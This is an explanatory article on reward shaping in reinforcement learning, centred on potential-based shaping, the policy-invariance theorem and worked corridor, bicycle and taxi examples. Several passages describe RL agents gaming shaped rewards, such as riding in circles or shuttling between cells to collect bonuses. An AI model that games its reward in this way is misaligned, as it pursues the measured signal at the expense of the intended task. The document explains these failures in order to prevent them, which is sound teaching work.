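# Expert-designed reward shaping that leaves the optimal policy unchanged

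## What is reward shaping, and how can it change the task?

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. In reward shaping, the designer adds extra terms to the reward that defines the task, so that the agent gets feedback earlier and more often. These terms usually come from someone who knows the domain. For example, a driving engineer knows that a car drifting towards the edge of its lane is at risk well before it leaves the road, and can penalise the agent as soon as it drifts. But the agent maximises its total reward, including the extra terms, and the behaviour that achieves this is not always the behaviour that does best at the task.

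The task reward defines the task, and the designer uses it to judge the trained agent. A shaping term is an extra reward that the agent receives only during training. The shaped reward is the sum of the two. In *Incorporating domain knowledge into reinforcement learning*, a set of lecture slides for an MIT transportation course, Wu (2026) writes the shaped reward for one step as r + F(s, s′), where r is the task reward and F is the shaping term, which depends on the state s before the step and the state s′ after it.

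### States, policies and returns

Researchers usually describe the setting as a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward for each transition, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. For a simulated car, the state might include its position and speed and the vehicles around it, and the action might be a steering angle and a throttle setting.

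A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. Following a policy for a whole episode produces a trajectory, which is the sequence of states, actions and rewards. The return is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, the discounted sum of the rewards in the trajectory. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third as much as an immediate one.

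The value of a state under a policy is the agent's expected return from that state onwards. An action value is the expected return if the agent takes a given action in that state and follows the policy afterwards. An optimal policy has the highest attainable value in every state. Many tasks have more than one optimal policy because actions can tie, so "the set of optimal policies" is more precise than "the optimal policy".

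An episode can end at a terminal state or at a time limit. A terminal state, such as the car having parked or crashed, ends the task, and no further reward can follow. A time limit only stops the simulator, perhaps after 60 seconds, with the car still on the road and more rewards ahead of it. An algorithm that treats the time limit as a terminal state learns that being on the road at second 60 is worth nothing. The distinction also matters for shaping, because some shaping terms depend on the reward or penalty the agent receives at the last step.

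### Why sparse rewards make learning slow

Rewards are sparse when few transitions have a nonzero reward. In one of Wu's examples, the agent is a car looking for a parking space on an icy grid. It receives +1 for reaching the space, −100 for hitting a pothole, and 0 for entering any other cell. The agent can learn from the penalty to avoid the pothole, but it gets no reward that would guide it to the space until it happens to drive in.

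Learning is slow because of how the agent updates its estimates. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the value of every action in every state. After each step, it moves that step's estimate part of the way towards r + γ max Q(s′, a′), the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action. If every estimate starts at zero, the target stays at zero until the agent receives a nonzero reward, so the agent can wander for hours without changing any estimate. When it first reaches the parking space, only the estimate for the last move goes up. The estimate for the move before that can rise only on a later visit, and so on backwards. If reaching the goal takes ten correct choices in a row between two actions, an agent that picks at random succeeds on average once in 1,024 attempts. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*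 (Bahrpeyma, 2026) still counts sparse and delayed rewards among the central obstacles to efficient learning.

An expert can supply some of the missing feedback at each step. A per-step term is one that the designer can compute from a single transition, such as a small penalty proportional to the car's distance from the centre of its lane. Other knowledge concerns the whole trip. For example, a passenger's comfort depends on how many times the car brakes hard during the trip, which the designer can't compute from a single transition. A per-trajectory term, which the designer computes from the history of the episode, can give a bonus at the end of any trip in which the car braked hard fewer than two times. The shaping return is the discounted sum of the extra rewards of either kind, and the total return is the task return plus the shaping return.

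Engineers use shaping terms to signal how "close" a trajectory is to optimal behaviour, as *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* puts it, but what "close" means is often not intuitive, and tuning the terms takes substantial time. Wu describes a lane-keeping reward that encourages the wrong behaviour. The designer gives the agent +1 whenever the car centres itself in its lane, so the agent learns to drift out and recentre repeatedly, collecting +1 each time.

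### The bicycle that rode in circles

The best-known case of this kind is *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998), in which Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and then to ride it to a goal 1,000 metres away. They used Sarsa(λ), an algorithm closely related to Q-learning. The second task is hard because the agent has to stay upright and navigate at the same time, and an agent that keeps falling over learns little about where the goal is. They therefore rewarded the agent for driving towards the goal, but in their first experiments they did not penalise it for driving away.

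The agent learned to ride in circles, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, around its starting point. It earned reward on the half of each lap that brought it closer to the distant goal and received no penalty on the half that took it further away. Each lap therefore gave it 40 to 100 metres of rewarded approach and returned it to where it began, so it could earn the same reward again. Circling was also easy to keep up because a bicycle is physically very stable on circles of a certain radius. Later retellings, including the one in *ELLA* (2021), a paper on guiding exploration with language instructions, tend to put the circles around the goal. Randløv and Alstrøm reported them around the start, which is arguably a worse failure because the agent made no progress towards the goal.

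A progress bonus rewards an agent for moving closer to the goal but doesn't penalize it for moving away, so the agent can keep collecting reward by moving in a loop. The distance reward in Safety-Gymnasium's *Goal* environments, a group of benchmark tasks in which a simulated robot has to reach a marked spot, includes this penalty. At every step the agent receives the previous distance to the spot minus the current distance, times a constant. Retreating therefore loses as much reward as approaching gains, and a full loop adds up to zero before discounting.

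About twenty years later, researchers using newer algorithms trained a single agent to balance the bicycle and steer it to the target without shaping. The learning algorithm affects how much a shaping term helps an agent, but not whether the term makes circling earn more reward than reaching the target.

### A corridor with three cells

The same failure occurs in an example small enough to check by hand. Cells 0, 1 and 2 lie in a row, and the goal, a terminal state, is to the right of cell 2. The agent starts in cell 0 and can move left or right, but moving left from cell 0 leaves it in place. The task reward is 1 on entering the goal and 0 otherwise, and γ = 0.9.

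Going straight to the goal takes three steps, with rewards 0, 0 and 1. The return is 0.9² × 1 = 0.81, and no policy does better.

Now a helpful designer adds a progress bonus of 1 for every step to the right. Going straight now brings rewards of 1, 1 and 2 (the last is the bonus plus the task reward), for a return of

1 + 0.9 × 1 + 0.81 × 2 = 3.52.

But the agent can also go to cell 2, step back to cell 1, go to cell 2 again, and never finish. Its rewards are then 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on for ever, and the return is

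1 + 0.9 × (1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + …) = 1 + 0.9 / 0.19 ≈ 5.74.

In cell 2, the agent can either collect 2 points and end the episode, or turn back and enter an endless loop worth about 4.74 from that moment on. Turning back maximises the shaped reward, so the designer has changed which policy is optimal. Poor training doesn't cause the shuttling, and a better algorithm would only find it more reliably.

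The bonus has this effect only if its size, b, is large enough. From cell 2, finishing at once is worth 1 + b, and one extra lap before finishing is worth 0.9b + 0.81(1 + b). The extra lap is worth more once b exceeds about 0.27. A smaller bonus leaves the straight run optimal, but the threshold falls as the agent gives more weight to the future, and at γ = 0.99 it is about 0.02. If the designer keeps the bonus of 1 but also subtracts 1 for every step back to the left, shuttling forever is worth only about 1.47, compared with 3.52 for going straight.

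### Adding to the task reward or replacing it

In the corridor, the designer left the task reward unchanged and added another reward to it. In the stricter usage, shaping means adding a reward in this way. *Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, a paper on teaching a simulated walker, describes the extra reward as a positive or negative artificial increment to the task's own rewards. Bahrpeyma likewise distinguishes additive shaping from reward replacement, in which a new reward takes the old one's place.

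A designer who adds a term to the task reward can still use the task reward to measure the agent. By that measure the shuttling agent scores 0 and a good agent scores 0.81, so the failure is easy to see. If the designer had instead deleted the reward at the goal and kept only the bonus, the shuttling agent would score 5.74 and the direct one 2.71, and the designer would see only signs of success on the training dashboard. In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, lecture slides on the theory of shaping, Klassen (2016) describes the additive procedure in the same way. The agent learns on a decision process with a modified reward, and the user then applies the policy to the original process, "with varying results".

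Yu, Wu and Ke, in *Test-driven Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Control*, point out that a reward function usually has to both define the goal and guide the learning, and that designers frequently write one formula for both. *CycleRL* (2026), for example, trains a bicycle controller in simulation and moves it to a real bicycle. Its reward formula combines a constant reward for every moment the bicycle stays up, rewards for matching the commanded speed and heading, and penalties for jerky control. The designers sensibly gave the tracking rewards more weight than the survival reward so that the agent would not settle for standing still. But because the whole formula is the objective, there is no separate task reward for judging whether the survival reward has changed the optimal policy.

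Shaping that leaves the optimal policy unchanged cannot fix a bad task reward. In another of Wu's examples, an agent rewarded for average traffic speed learns to block the on-ramp. If average speed is the task reward, then blocking the ramp is good behaviour by the designer's own measure, and this kind of shaping will preserve it.

### Three aims that are easy to confuse

People who call a shaping term "safe" or "good" may mean any of three things. The first is policy invariance, which means that the task reward and the shaped reward have the same set of optimal policies. *ELLA* states this as two requirements: the shaped reward should introduce no new optimal policies, and it should keep all the old ones. The second, a stronger property, is that the two rewards rank all policies in the same order, including suboptimal ones. The third is that the agent learns faster.

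The corridor shows how the first two differ. We can compare three policies there. One goes straight to the goal. Another pushes right in cell 0 only once in a hundred tries, but goes straight to the goal after that. The third moves back and forth between cells 1 and 2 forever.

| Policy | Task reward only | With a bonus of 1 | With a bonus of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the goal | 0.81 | 3.52 | 1.35 |
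| Reluctant starter | 0.07 | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| Endless shuttle | 0 | 5.74 | 1.15 |

With a bonus of 0.2, the straight run is still the only optimal policy, but the ranking of the other policies changes. The reluctant starter scores higher than the shuttle on the task reward, because it eventually arrives, but much lower on the shaped reward. This matters because agents often don't reach the optimum. If training stops early or gets stuck, the designer is left with whichever imperfect policy the shaped reward favoured. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) catalogues more generally which changes to a reward leave which of the objects derived from it unchanged, and partially orders these invariances.

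Whether shaping speeds up learning is a separate question, because learning speed depends on the algorithm and the quality of the expert's advice as well as on the reward. A shaping term that is zero everywhere preserves the optimal policies and the whole ranking but doesn't speed up learning. The progress bonus of 1 gives the agent plenty of early feedback, but the agent learns to shuttle back and forth.

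In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) traced some well-known shaping "bugs" to extra rewards that were not potential-based. Potential-based rewards are calculated from differences in Φ, a number assigned to each state to represent how promising it is. They proved that adding rewards of this form leaves the optimal policy unchanged, and they reported substantial reductions in learning time. The proof holds for any Φ the expert chooses, even a misleading one, but the reductions in learning time are experimental results for the particular potentials they tried.

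## Which per-step rewards leave the optimal policy unchanged?

Only one kind of per-step term preserves the optimal policies in every environment. It has the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where Φ(s) is the potential of the state the agent leaves and Φ(s′) is the potential of the state it enters. Ng, Harada and Russell proved this in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. Their theorem concerns a decision process with task reward r, to which a designer adds a term F(s, a, s′) that may depend on the state, the action and the next state. It has two directions:

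- Sufficiency: if some function Φ satisfies F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) on every transition, then every policy that is optimal for r + F is also optimal for r, and vice versa.
- Necessity: if no such function exists, then there are transition probabilities and a task reward for which an optimal policy for r + F is not optimal for r.

The statement above assumes a discount factor below 1. For γ = 1, Klassen's slides on *Policy invariance under reward transformations* also require that every policy eventually reach a terminal state and that Φ be zero there. The theorem takes Φ as fixed throughout training; potentials that change during training need a slightly different term. Multiplying the whole reward by a positive number also leaves the optimal policy unchanged, because it scales every return by the same factor, so the necessity half of the theorem applies only to terms added to the reward.

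### Why the potentials cancel

The shaping return of a three-step trajectory is

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀).

The agent receives γΦ(s₁) for arriving in s₁ and pays back exactly γΦ(s₁) when it leaves, one step later. The same happens at s₂. Sums that collapse in this way are called telescoping, and over T steps the result is

shaping return = γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

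If the trajectory never ends, γ^T Φ(s_T) shrinks to zero as T grows, because γ^T shrinks to zero and Φ is bounded. If the trajectory ends in a terminal state with potential zero, the term is exactly zero. Either way, only −Φ(s₀) remains, which depends on the agent's starting state and not on its actions.

The identity holds for each trajectory, so it also holds on average when the environment is random. Adding the term therefore subtracts exactly Φ(s) from the value of each state s under every policy, optimal or not. As a result, the task reward and the shaped reward rank all policies in the same order from any given starting state, which is a stronger property than leaving the optimal policy unchanged. A policy that falls 0.05 short of the optimum under the shaped reward also falls 0.05 short under the task reward. The small progress bonus in the previous section preserved the optimal policy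 in the corridor but not this ranking.

Klassen's slides prove the same result from the Bellman equation, which defines the optimal action values Q* by

Q*(s, a) = E[r + γ max Q*(s′, a′)],

where E is the average over next states and the maximum runs over the next action a′. Subtract Φ(s) from both sides, then add γΦ(s′) inside the average and subtract it again inside the maximum:

Q*(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max (Q*(s′, a′) − Φ(s′))].

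This is the Bellman equation for the shaped reward, with Q* − Φ in place of Q*. For γ below 1, the equation has only one bounded solution, so the optimal action values under the shaped reward are Q*(s, a) − Φ(s). In each state, subtracting Φ(s) changes every action's value by the same amount, so the best action stays the best. Neither proof uses any property of Φ beyond boundedness, so the result also holds for misleading potentials.

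### The corridor with a potential

In this example, cells 0, 1 and 2 of the corridor have potentials 0, 1 and 2, and the terminal goal has potential 0. With γ = 0.9, an agent that goes straight to the goal earns the following shaping rewards.

| Step | Shaping reward | Discounted to the start |
|---|---|---|
| Cell 0 to cell 1 | 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Cell 1 to cell 2 | 0.9 × 2 − 1 = 0.8 | 0.72 |
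| Cell 2 to the goal | 0.9 × 0 − 2 = −2 | −1.62 |

The discounted sum is 0, which is −Φ(cell 0). On the last step, the agent gets 1 for reaching the goal and loses 2 in shaping, a net reward of −1. Finishing is still better than turning back. Under the task reward, finishing from cell 2 is worth 1, and turning back, then returning and finishing, is worth 0.81. The potential lowers both values by 2, to −1 and −1.19, so the gap stays 0.19.

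The agent no longer gains from the loop that made the progress bonus fail. Going from cell 1 to cell 2 earns 0.8, and going back earns 0.9 × 1 − 2 = −1.1, so a lap is worth 0.8 − 0.9 × 1.1 = −0.19. An agent that shuttles forever earns 0.9 on its first step and, after discounting, loses 0.9 over all later laps. Its shaping return is therefore 0, the same as for the agent that goes straight.

Whether a potential penalizes loops depends on the sign of Φ. An expert might set Φ to minus the number of steps to the goal, which gives the cells potentials of −3, −2, −1 and 0. A lap between cells 1 and 2 then earns 1.1 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.38, and the agent can repeat it indefinitely. The guarantee still holds, because shuttling forever and going straight to the goal both have a shaping return of −Φ(cell 0) = 3. Bahrpeyma makes this point against the common claim that a cycle generates no shaping reward.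 Cycles can generate it, but no policy can use them to gain an advantage it lacks under the task reward.

Leaving out the factor γ in front of Φ(s′) can undo the guarantee. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives Φ(s′) − Φ(s) as an example of a shaping reward whose effect depends on the transition probabilities. It equals the correct term plus (1 − γ)Φ(s′), a small extra reward at every step for being in a state with a high potential. In the corridor with potentials 0, 1, 2 and 0, the straight run now has a shaped return of 1.09 and the endless shuttle has 1.47, so the agent does better by staying near the goal and never entering it. Safety-Gymnasium's distance reward also lacks the γ. Its potential is minus the distance, so the extra term is a small penalty for being far away, which at least encourages the agent to get closer.

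### Why no other form is safe everywhere

To prove necessity, one takes a shaping term that isn't potential-based and builds an environment in which it changes the optimal policy. Suppose the agent can go from state A to a terminal state either directly or through state B. The shaping return is F(A, end) on the direct route and F(A, B) + γF(B, end) on the route through B.

If these amounts are equal for every choice of A and B, the term is potential-based, because setting Φ(s) = −F(s, end) turns the equality into F(A, B) = γΦ(B) − Φ(A). So if a term isn't potential-based, there are some A and B for which one route earns δ more shaping than the other. If the task reward makes the other route better by δ/2, the shaped reward reverses the order, and its optimal policy takes the wrong route. If F also depends on the action, two actions that lead to the same next state can replace the two routes.

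The same bonus can preserve the optimal policy on one map and change it on another. In the original corridor, a progress bonus of 0.2 left the straight run optimal. Suppose a new passage leads from cell 1 directly to the goal, and taking it also earns the bonus. Under the task reward alone, the shortcut from cell 1 is worth 1 and the old route through cell 2 is worth 0.9. With the bonus, the shortcut is worth 1.2 and the old route is worth 0.2 + 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.28, so the agent takes the longer route to collect the bonus twice.

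The potential-based form is therefore necessary only when a designer wants to guarantee that the optimal policy stays unchanged without knowing the transition probabilities. Bahrpeyma notes that readers sometimes take the theorem to mean that every useful shaping signal must be potential-based, which is a stronger claim than Ng, Harada and Russell made. Many other terms are harmless in particular environments. For example, a reward of 1 whenever rain starts in a driving simulator isn't potential-based, but if the car can't affect the weather and every drive lasts equally long, all policies collect the same expected amount from it.

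Grześ's version of the proof makes the role of the environment explicit. It uses the expected discounted number of times the agent takes each action in each state. The agent can only leave a state that it has entered or started in, so arrivals and departures balance. If the agent gains Φ(s) each time it arrives in s and loses Φ(s) each time it leaves, with the correct discounting, the total is minus the average potential of the starting state and doesn't depend on the action counts. With any other form of F, the total generally does depend on them, and the agent can raise it by changing how it acts.

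A shaping reward F can still leave the optimal policy unchanged by coincidence. Grześ gives the case where the expected value of F is the same constant after every action in every state, so the agent in effect receives a fixed amount per step. In a task that never ends, this doesn't affect which policy is optimal. But the designer would have to fit F to the transition probabilities, which are usually unknown where reinforcement learning is used.

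### Terminal states need a potential of zero

The telescoped sum contains γ^T Φ(s_T), the discounted potential of the last state. In an episodic task, the agent's actions determine which state that is and when the agent reaches it. Unless the potential there is zero, the agent gets a reward for ending the episode in one state rather than another.

A shaping term can have the form the theorem requires and still change the optimal policy. Suppose the agent is one step away from two exits, with rewards of 1 and 0.8, so it should take the first. If the expert gives the second exit a potential of 0.5 and every other state a potential of zero, then with γ = 0.9 the second exit is worth 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1.25, and the agent chooses it.

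This happens because a training program stops the episode at the exit, while the theorem for γ < 1 assumes the agent stays in a terminal state forever. An agent that stayed in the second exit would receive γ × 0.5 − 0.5 = −0.05 on every later step, and the discounted sum of these penalties would exactly cancel the 0.45 it gained by entering. Since the program never applies the penalties, the agent keeps the gain. Setting the terminal potential to zero removes the gain, so no later penalties are needed to cancel it.

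Grześ's own counterexample is more extreme. One exit has a task reward of 100 and a potential of 10, and the other has a task reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000. The agent prefers the second exit for any discount factor above 10/99, or about 0.1. Grześ had earlier proposed a different repair, setting the shaping reward on the final transition to zero, but he shows in the 2017 paper that it fails. The potential of the second-to-last state is then never subtracted, so the agent can gain by choosing which state to finish from. In the corridor, this repair would delete the −2 that makes the sum correct.

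Giving every terminal state the same nonzero potential C leaves the optimal policy unchanged only if there is no discounting and every episode reaches a terminal state. The agent then collects C exactly once whatever it does. With discounting, it collects γ^T C in an episode of length T, which is larger for shorter episodes if C is positive. This rewards the agent for ending episodes early, which in driving it can do by crashing.

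The rule also shows how to handle a constant reward per step, such as CycleRL's reward for every moment the bicycle stays up. In a task that never ends, a constant c is potential-based, with Φ = −c/(1 − γ) in every state, so it leaves the optimal policy unchanged. In the corridor, which ends at the goal, it can change the optimal policy. With c = 0.2, an agent that never reaches the goal collects 2, and one that goes straight there collects about 1.35. The terminal rule raises Φ(goal) from −2 to 0, which adds γ × 2 = 1.8 to the reward for the final step. This makes up for the later per-step rewards the agent loses by finishing. The straight run is then worth 2.81, which restores its original lead of 0.81 over never finishing.

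A similar issue arises in algorithms that plan with a learned model, such as R-max. R-max treats any state it hasn't visited often enough as the end of the plan and assigns it the highest possible value, so the agent goes there to learn more. Grześ shows that if the designer gives every unknown state a potential of zero, shaping has no effect on exploration, however good the expert's advice is. If the unknown states have zero or positive potentials and the true terminal states keep a potential of zero, R-max remains optimistic and the agent can try the promising unknown states first.

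### What time limits do

Grześ applies the terminal rule to every state where a trajectory stops, including the state the agent occupies when the step limit runs out. That state's potential is zero only for that trajectory. If the agent passes through it in the middle of another episode, the state keeps its usual potential.

That is right when the time limit is part of the task and rewards after the limit don't count. The agent should then also observe the remaining time, because the same position can have a different expected return with one step left than with a hundred.

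Many simulators impose a time limit only for convenience, and the learning algorithm adds its own estimate of the rewards that would have followed. In that case the designer should keep the last state's potential at its usual value. The estimate is of shaped rewards, so it is already lower by Φ(s_T), which, once discounted, cancels the γ^T Φ(s_T) left over in the telescoped sum. Setting the last potential to zero as well would subtract that term twice. The shaping code and the time-limit code have to agree on which case applies, and a mismatch may not show in the training curve.

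How much an error matters depends on γ and the length of the episode. A 60-second drive with ten decisions a second has 600 steps. At γ = 0.99, discounting back to the start reduces the final potential to about 0.2% of its value in that drive, compared with 55% in a 60-step episode. Grześ reconciles this with an earlier finding by Eck and colleagues that, with nonzero final potentials, invariance holds only in the limit of an infinitely long horizon. Invariance holds for episodes of any length if the final potential is zero.

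### Policies that are random by design

Many modern algorithms maximise the return plus an entropy bonus, an extra reward for keeping the choice of action random. The optimal policy for this objective, often called the soft optimal policy, chooses each action with probability proportional to e raised to the action's value, where the value includes future entropy bonuses. Every action therefore has some chance of being chosen, and actions with higher values are more likely.

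Potential-based terms also leave the maximum causal entropy policy unchanged. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that the soft action values also shift by −Φ(s). This multiplies the exponential of every action value in a state by the same factor, which cancels when the probabilities are normalised.

Multiplying the whole reward by a positive number can now change the optimal policy. Consider two actions that end the episode with rewards of 1 and 0.8. The soft optimal policy chooses the better one 55% of the time. If the designer multiplies both rewards by 10, that rises to 88%. Gleave and Toyer note that larger rewards tend to make the policy less random and smaller ones more random. Normalising rewards to a convenient range therefore changes the optimal policy of such an agent, unless the weight on the entropy bonus changes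 in proportion. Multiplying only the shaping term leaves the optimal policy unchanged, because the result is the shaping term for another potential, which the guarantee also covers.

### When the agent sees only part of the state

A driving agent can't see a pedestrian behind a parked van. Researchers model this as a partially observable Markov decision process, in which the agent's observations reveal only part of the state. The agent may need to remember earlier observations to act well.

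The telescoping argument still holds when the agent can't observe the full state, because it depends only on the rewards added along a trajectory. A designer can compute Φ from the simulator's full state, including the hidden pedestrian, and the shaping return is still −Φ(s₀). The agent may not know s₀, but it can't change it either, so every policy loses the same expected amount. *Vision-Based Generic Potential Function for Policy Alignment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a proof for this setting, based on the fact that shaping changes the reward but not the possible sequences of states and actions.

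The potential can also be a function of the observation. Devlin and Kudenko (2011), in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, remark that the same arguments apply, but they warn that the agents may not converge if the potential is unsuitable. Their proofs and experiments assume that the agents observe the full state. Potentials based on hidden information also make the shaping rewards noisy. If two states look identical to the agent but have different potentials, the agent receives different shaping rewards for what seems to be the same step and has to average out the noise.

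### When several agents learn at once

When several agents each have their own reward, usually no single policy is best for all of them. The standard substitute is a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies, one per agent, in which no agent can raise its return by changing only its own policy.

Devlin and Kudenko proved that potential-based shaping preserves the set of Nash equilibria. When the policies of all the other agents are fixed, the remaining agent faces an ordinary decision problem. Shaping lowers its return by Φ(s₀) whatever it does, so its best responses don't change. This applies to each agent, whether or not the others receive shaping. In *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (2014), Lu, Schwartz and Givigi let each agent have its own potential and proved that the potential-based form is also necessary. If the terms aren't potential-based,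 there may be a game in which an equilibrium under the shaped rewards is not an equilibrium under the original rewards.

Some designers want to change the equilibria. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) uses the prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. If each agent's reward becomes the sum of the two rewards, mutual cooperation is the only equilibrium. That may be a good idea, but it changes the game, so the designer should treat the sum as a new task reward rather than as shaping.

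The guarantee is also less reassuring with several agents than with one. Tabular Q-learning finds an optimal policy for a single agent if it runs for long enough with enough exploration, so a bad potential only slows learning. With several agents, a game can have good and bad equilibria, and shaping can affect which one they reach. Devlin and Kudenko explain this through the agents' initial beliefs. Wiewiora showed in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that learning with a potential amounts to starting with different action values, and the outcome for a group of learners is known to depend heavily on their starting point.

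They tested it on a small coordination game with two agents. The first agent's opening move takes both of them either to a safe branch worth 9 or to a state where they must choose again. If their choices there match, they get 10, and if not, −10. Taking the safe branch is an equilibrium, and so is matching on either action. Mismatching is not, because the first agent would do better to take the safe branch. Devlin and Kudenko ran Q-learning 100 times under each of several shaping schemes:

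| Shaping | Behaviour the agents settled on |
|---|---|
| None | Matching in 72% of cases |
| Potential that favours matching | Matching in 100% |
| Potential that favours mismatching | The safe branch, with matching at 0% |
| Non-potential reward for mismatching | Mismatching |

The misleading potential cost the agents the best outcome, but it couldn't make them settle on mismatching. The reward that wasn't potential-based could.

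Even that protection depends on the terminal rule. Grześ considers a version of the same game that stops after two moves, when the agents arrive in the mismatch state. No later step cancels the shaping reward for reaching that state, so going there becomes a new equilibrium if the state's potential is large enough.

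## How is expert knowledge written as a potential?

Policy invariance holds for any potential, so the theorem doesn't help an expert choose one. In principle the best choice is the optimal value function V*, where V*(s) is the expected return from state s if the agent acts optimally. Experts rarely know V*, but they often know which states are closer to success and can use this to guess V*.

### Why the optimal value function is the ideal potential

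Shaping lowers the optimal value of every state by Φ(s). If Φ = V*, the optimal value under the shaped reward is therefore zero everywhere. The best action in each state has a value of 0, and every other action has a negative value equal to what the agent loses by taking it. In the corridor, V* is 0.81, 0.9 and 1 in cells 0, 1 and 2, which gives these rewards at γ = 0.9:

| Move | Task reward | Shaping reward | Shaped reward |
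|---|---|---|---|
| Right from cell 0 | 0 | 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.81 = 0 | 0 |
| Right from cell 1 | 0 | 0.9 × 1 − 0.9 = 0 | 0 |
| Right from cell 2 | 1 | 0 − 1 = −1 | 0 |
| Left from cell 0 (stays put) | 0 | 0.9 × 0.81 − 0.81 | −0.081 |
| Left from cell 1 | 0 | 0.9 × 0.81 − 0.9 | −0.171 |
| Left from cell 2 | 0 | 0.9 × 0.9 − 1 | −0.19 |

An agent that considers only the next reward already chooses the right action. *Reward Shaping via Meta-Learning* (2019) identifies this as the theoretical optimum for credit assignment, the problem of working out which actions led to a reward.

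Wiewiora's equivalence between shaping and starting values leads to the same conclusion, because an agent that starts at V* already has the optimal state values. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, notes that the equivalence holds when the agent keeps its estimates in a table. Bahrpeyma adds that the agent must also choose actions by comparing their values, and that the equivalence doesn't automatically extend to neural networks.

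In practice the potential approximates V*, since an expert who knew V* would not need to train an agent. The approximation doesn't have to be accurate everywhere. If no action gives a task reward on the next step and each action has a deterministic outcome, Φ only needs to be highest at the best state the agent can reach next. The quality of the approximation still affects learning speed, and *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that sample efficiency varies with how the designer defines the potential.

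### Distance to the goal

If reaching the goal is worth 1 and the shortest route takes d steps, then V* = γ^(d−1). A simpler potential that ranks states in the same order is

Φ(s) = 1 − d(s)/D,

where d(s) is the distance to the goal and D is the largest possible distance. Suppose a car is 40 metres from its space in a car park where D is 100 metres, so its potential is 0.6. At γ = 0.99, driving 2 metres closer earns 0.99 × 0.62 − 0.6 = 0.0138, driving 2 metres away costs 0.0258, and standing still costs 0.006.

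Straight-line distance is a poor estimate of V* when the route bends. If a fence separates the car from the space, this distance has a local optimum at the fence, where every move looks worse than staying. The shortest drivable distance doesn't have this problem but is harder to compute. *Visual processing in context of reinforcement learning* (2022) describes another fix, in which the designer adds "anti-goals" at the local optima so that the agent learns to avoid them.

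### Completed subgoals

When a task has stages, an expert can use

Φ(s) = c × n(s),

where n(s) is the number of subgoals that hold in state s and c is a positive constant. In DoorKey, a task from the MiniGrid collection of grid worlds, the agent has to pick up a key, open a door and reach a goal. With c = 0.3 and γ = 0.99, picking up the key earns 0.297 and dropping it costs 0.3, so the agent can't profit by doing both repeatedly. Opening the door earns 0.294. On entering the goal, the agent pays back 0.6.

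Many designers instead give a fixed bonus and never take it back. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) cites +0.2 for picking up a key as a typical example. Giving the bonus only once per episode stops the agent from collecting it repeatedly, but the paper points out that the bonus can still change which trajectory the agent prefers. An agent that could reach the goal without the key might detour to fetch it.

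Counting subgoals treats every stage as equally long. If finding the key takes 100 steps and the rest of the task takes 10, V* rises mostly during the search for the key. An expert who knows this should give the key more than a third of the total potential.

### Closeness to a demonstration

An expert who can't describe good states may be able to show some. Suppose a person parks the car once and the program records N states along the way, s₁ to s_N. One possible potential is

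Φ(s) = max over i of (i/N) × exp(−‖s − sᵢ‖² / 2σ²),

where ‖s − sᵢ‖ is the distance between the current state and the i-th recorded one, and σ sets how quickly the potential falls off away from the recorded route.

With ten recorded states that are far apart compared with σ, going from the fourth to the fifth gives a shaping reward of 0.99 × 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.095. Straying from the fourth by a distance σ reduces the potential to about 0.24 and gives a shaping reward of −0.16. The factor i/N makes the potential increase along the route. Without it, all ten recorded states would have a potential of 1, and the agent would get the same shaping reward for driving along the route as for stopping on it.

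*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (Müller and Kudenko, 2026) lists several earlier methods that derive potentials from demonstrations. Because the potential doesn't change which policy is optimal, the agent can still outperform its demonstrator. In the formula above, Φ is close to zero and nearly flat far from the recorded route, so an agent that starts there gets almost no guidance.

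### Progress through a plan or a reward machine

An expert can also write down the rules of a task and let a planning program work out the steps. STRIPS, a formal planning language, describes each operation by the conditions it requires and the changes it makes. Researchers had used this knowledge to generate potentials for single agents before Devlin and Kudenko extended the approach to several agents in *Plan-based reward shaping for multi-agent reinforcement learning*. A simple version sets Φ to a constant times the number of the latest plan step the agent has reached.

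A reward machine is a finite automaton that tracks which stage of a task the agent is in. For a taxi, one stage u could be "fetching" and another "carrying". The expert could define

- Φ(s, fetching) = 0.5 × closeness to the passenger,
- Φ(s, carrying) = 0.5 + 0.5 × closeness to the destination,

with closeness between 0 and 1, and a potential of zero after the drop-off. The taxi should often leave the same street corner in different directions before and after the pick-up, and no potential based on position alone could guide it both times.

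The potential at that corner changes during the episode, but Bahrpeyma points out that the function itself is fixed. Its input is the pair (s, u), and the original theorem covers it once the pair counts as the state. The arrival term therefore has to use the new stage as well as the new position:

F = γΦ(s′, u′) − Φ(s, u).

If the taxi picks up its passenger at a corner where the closeness to the destination is 0.2, the arrival potential is 0.6, not the 0.5 of the fetching stage.

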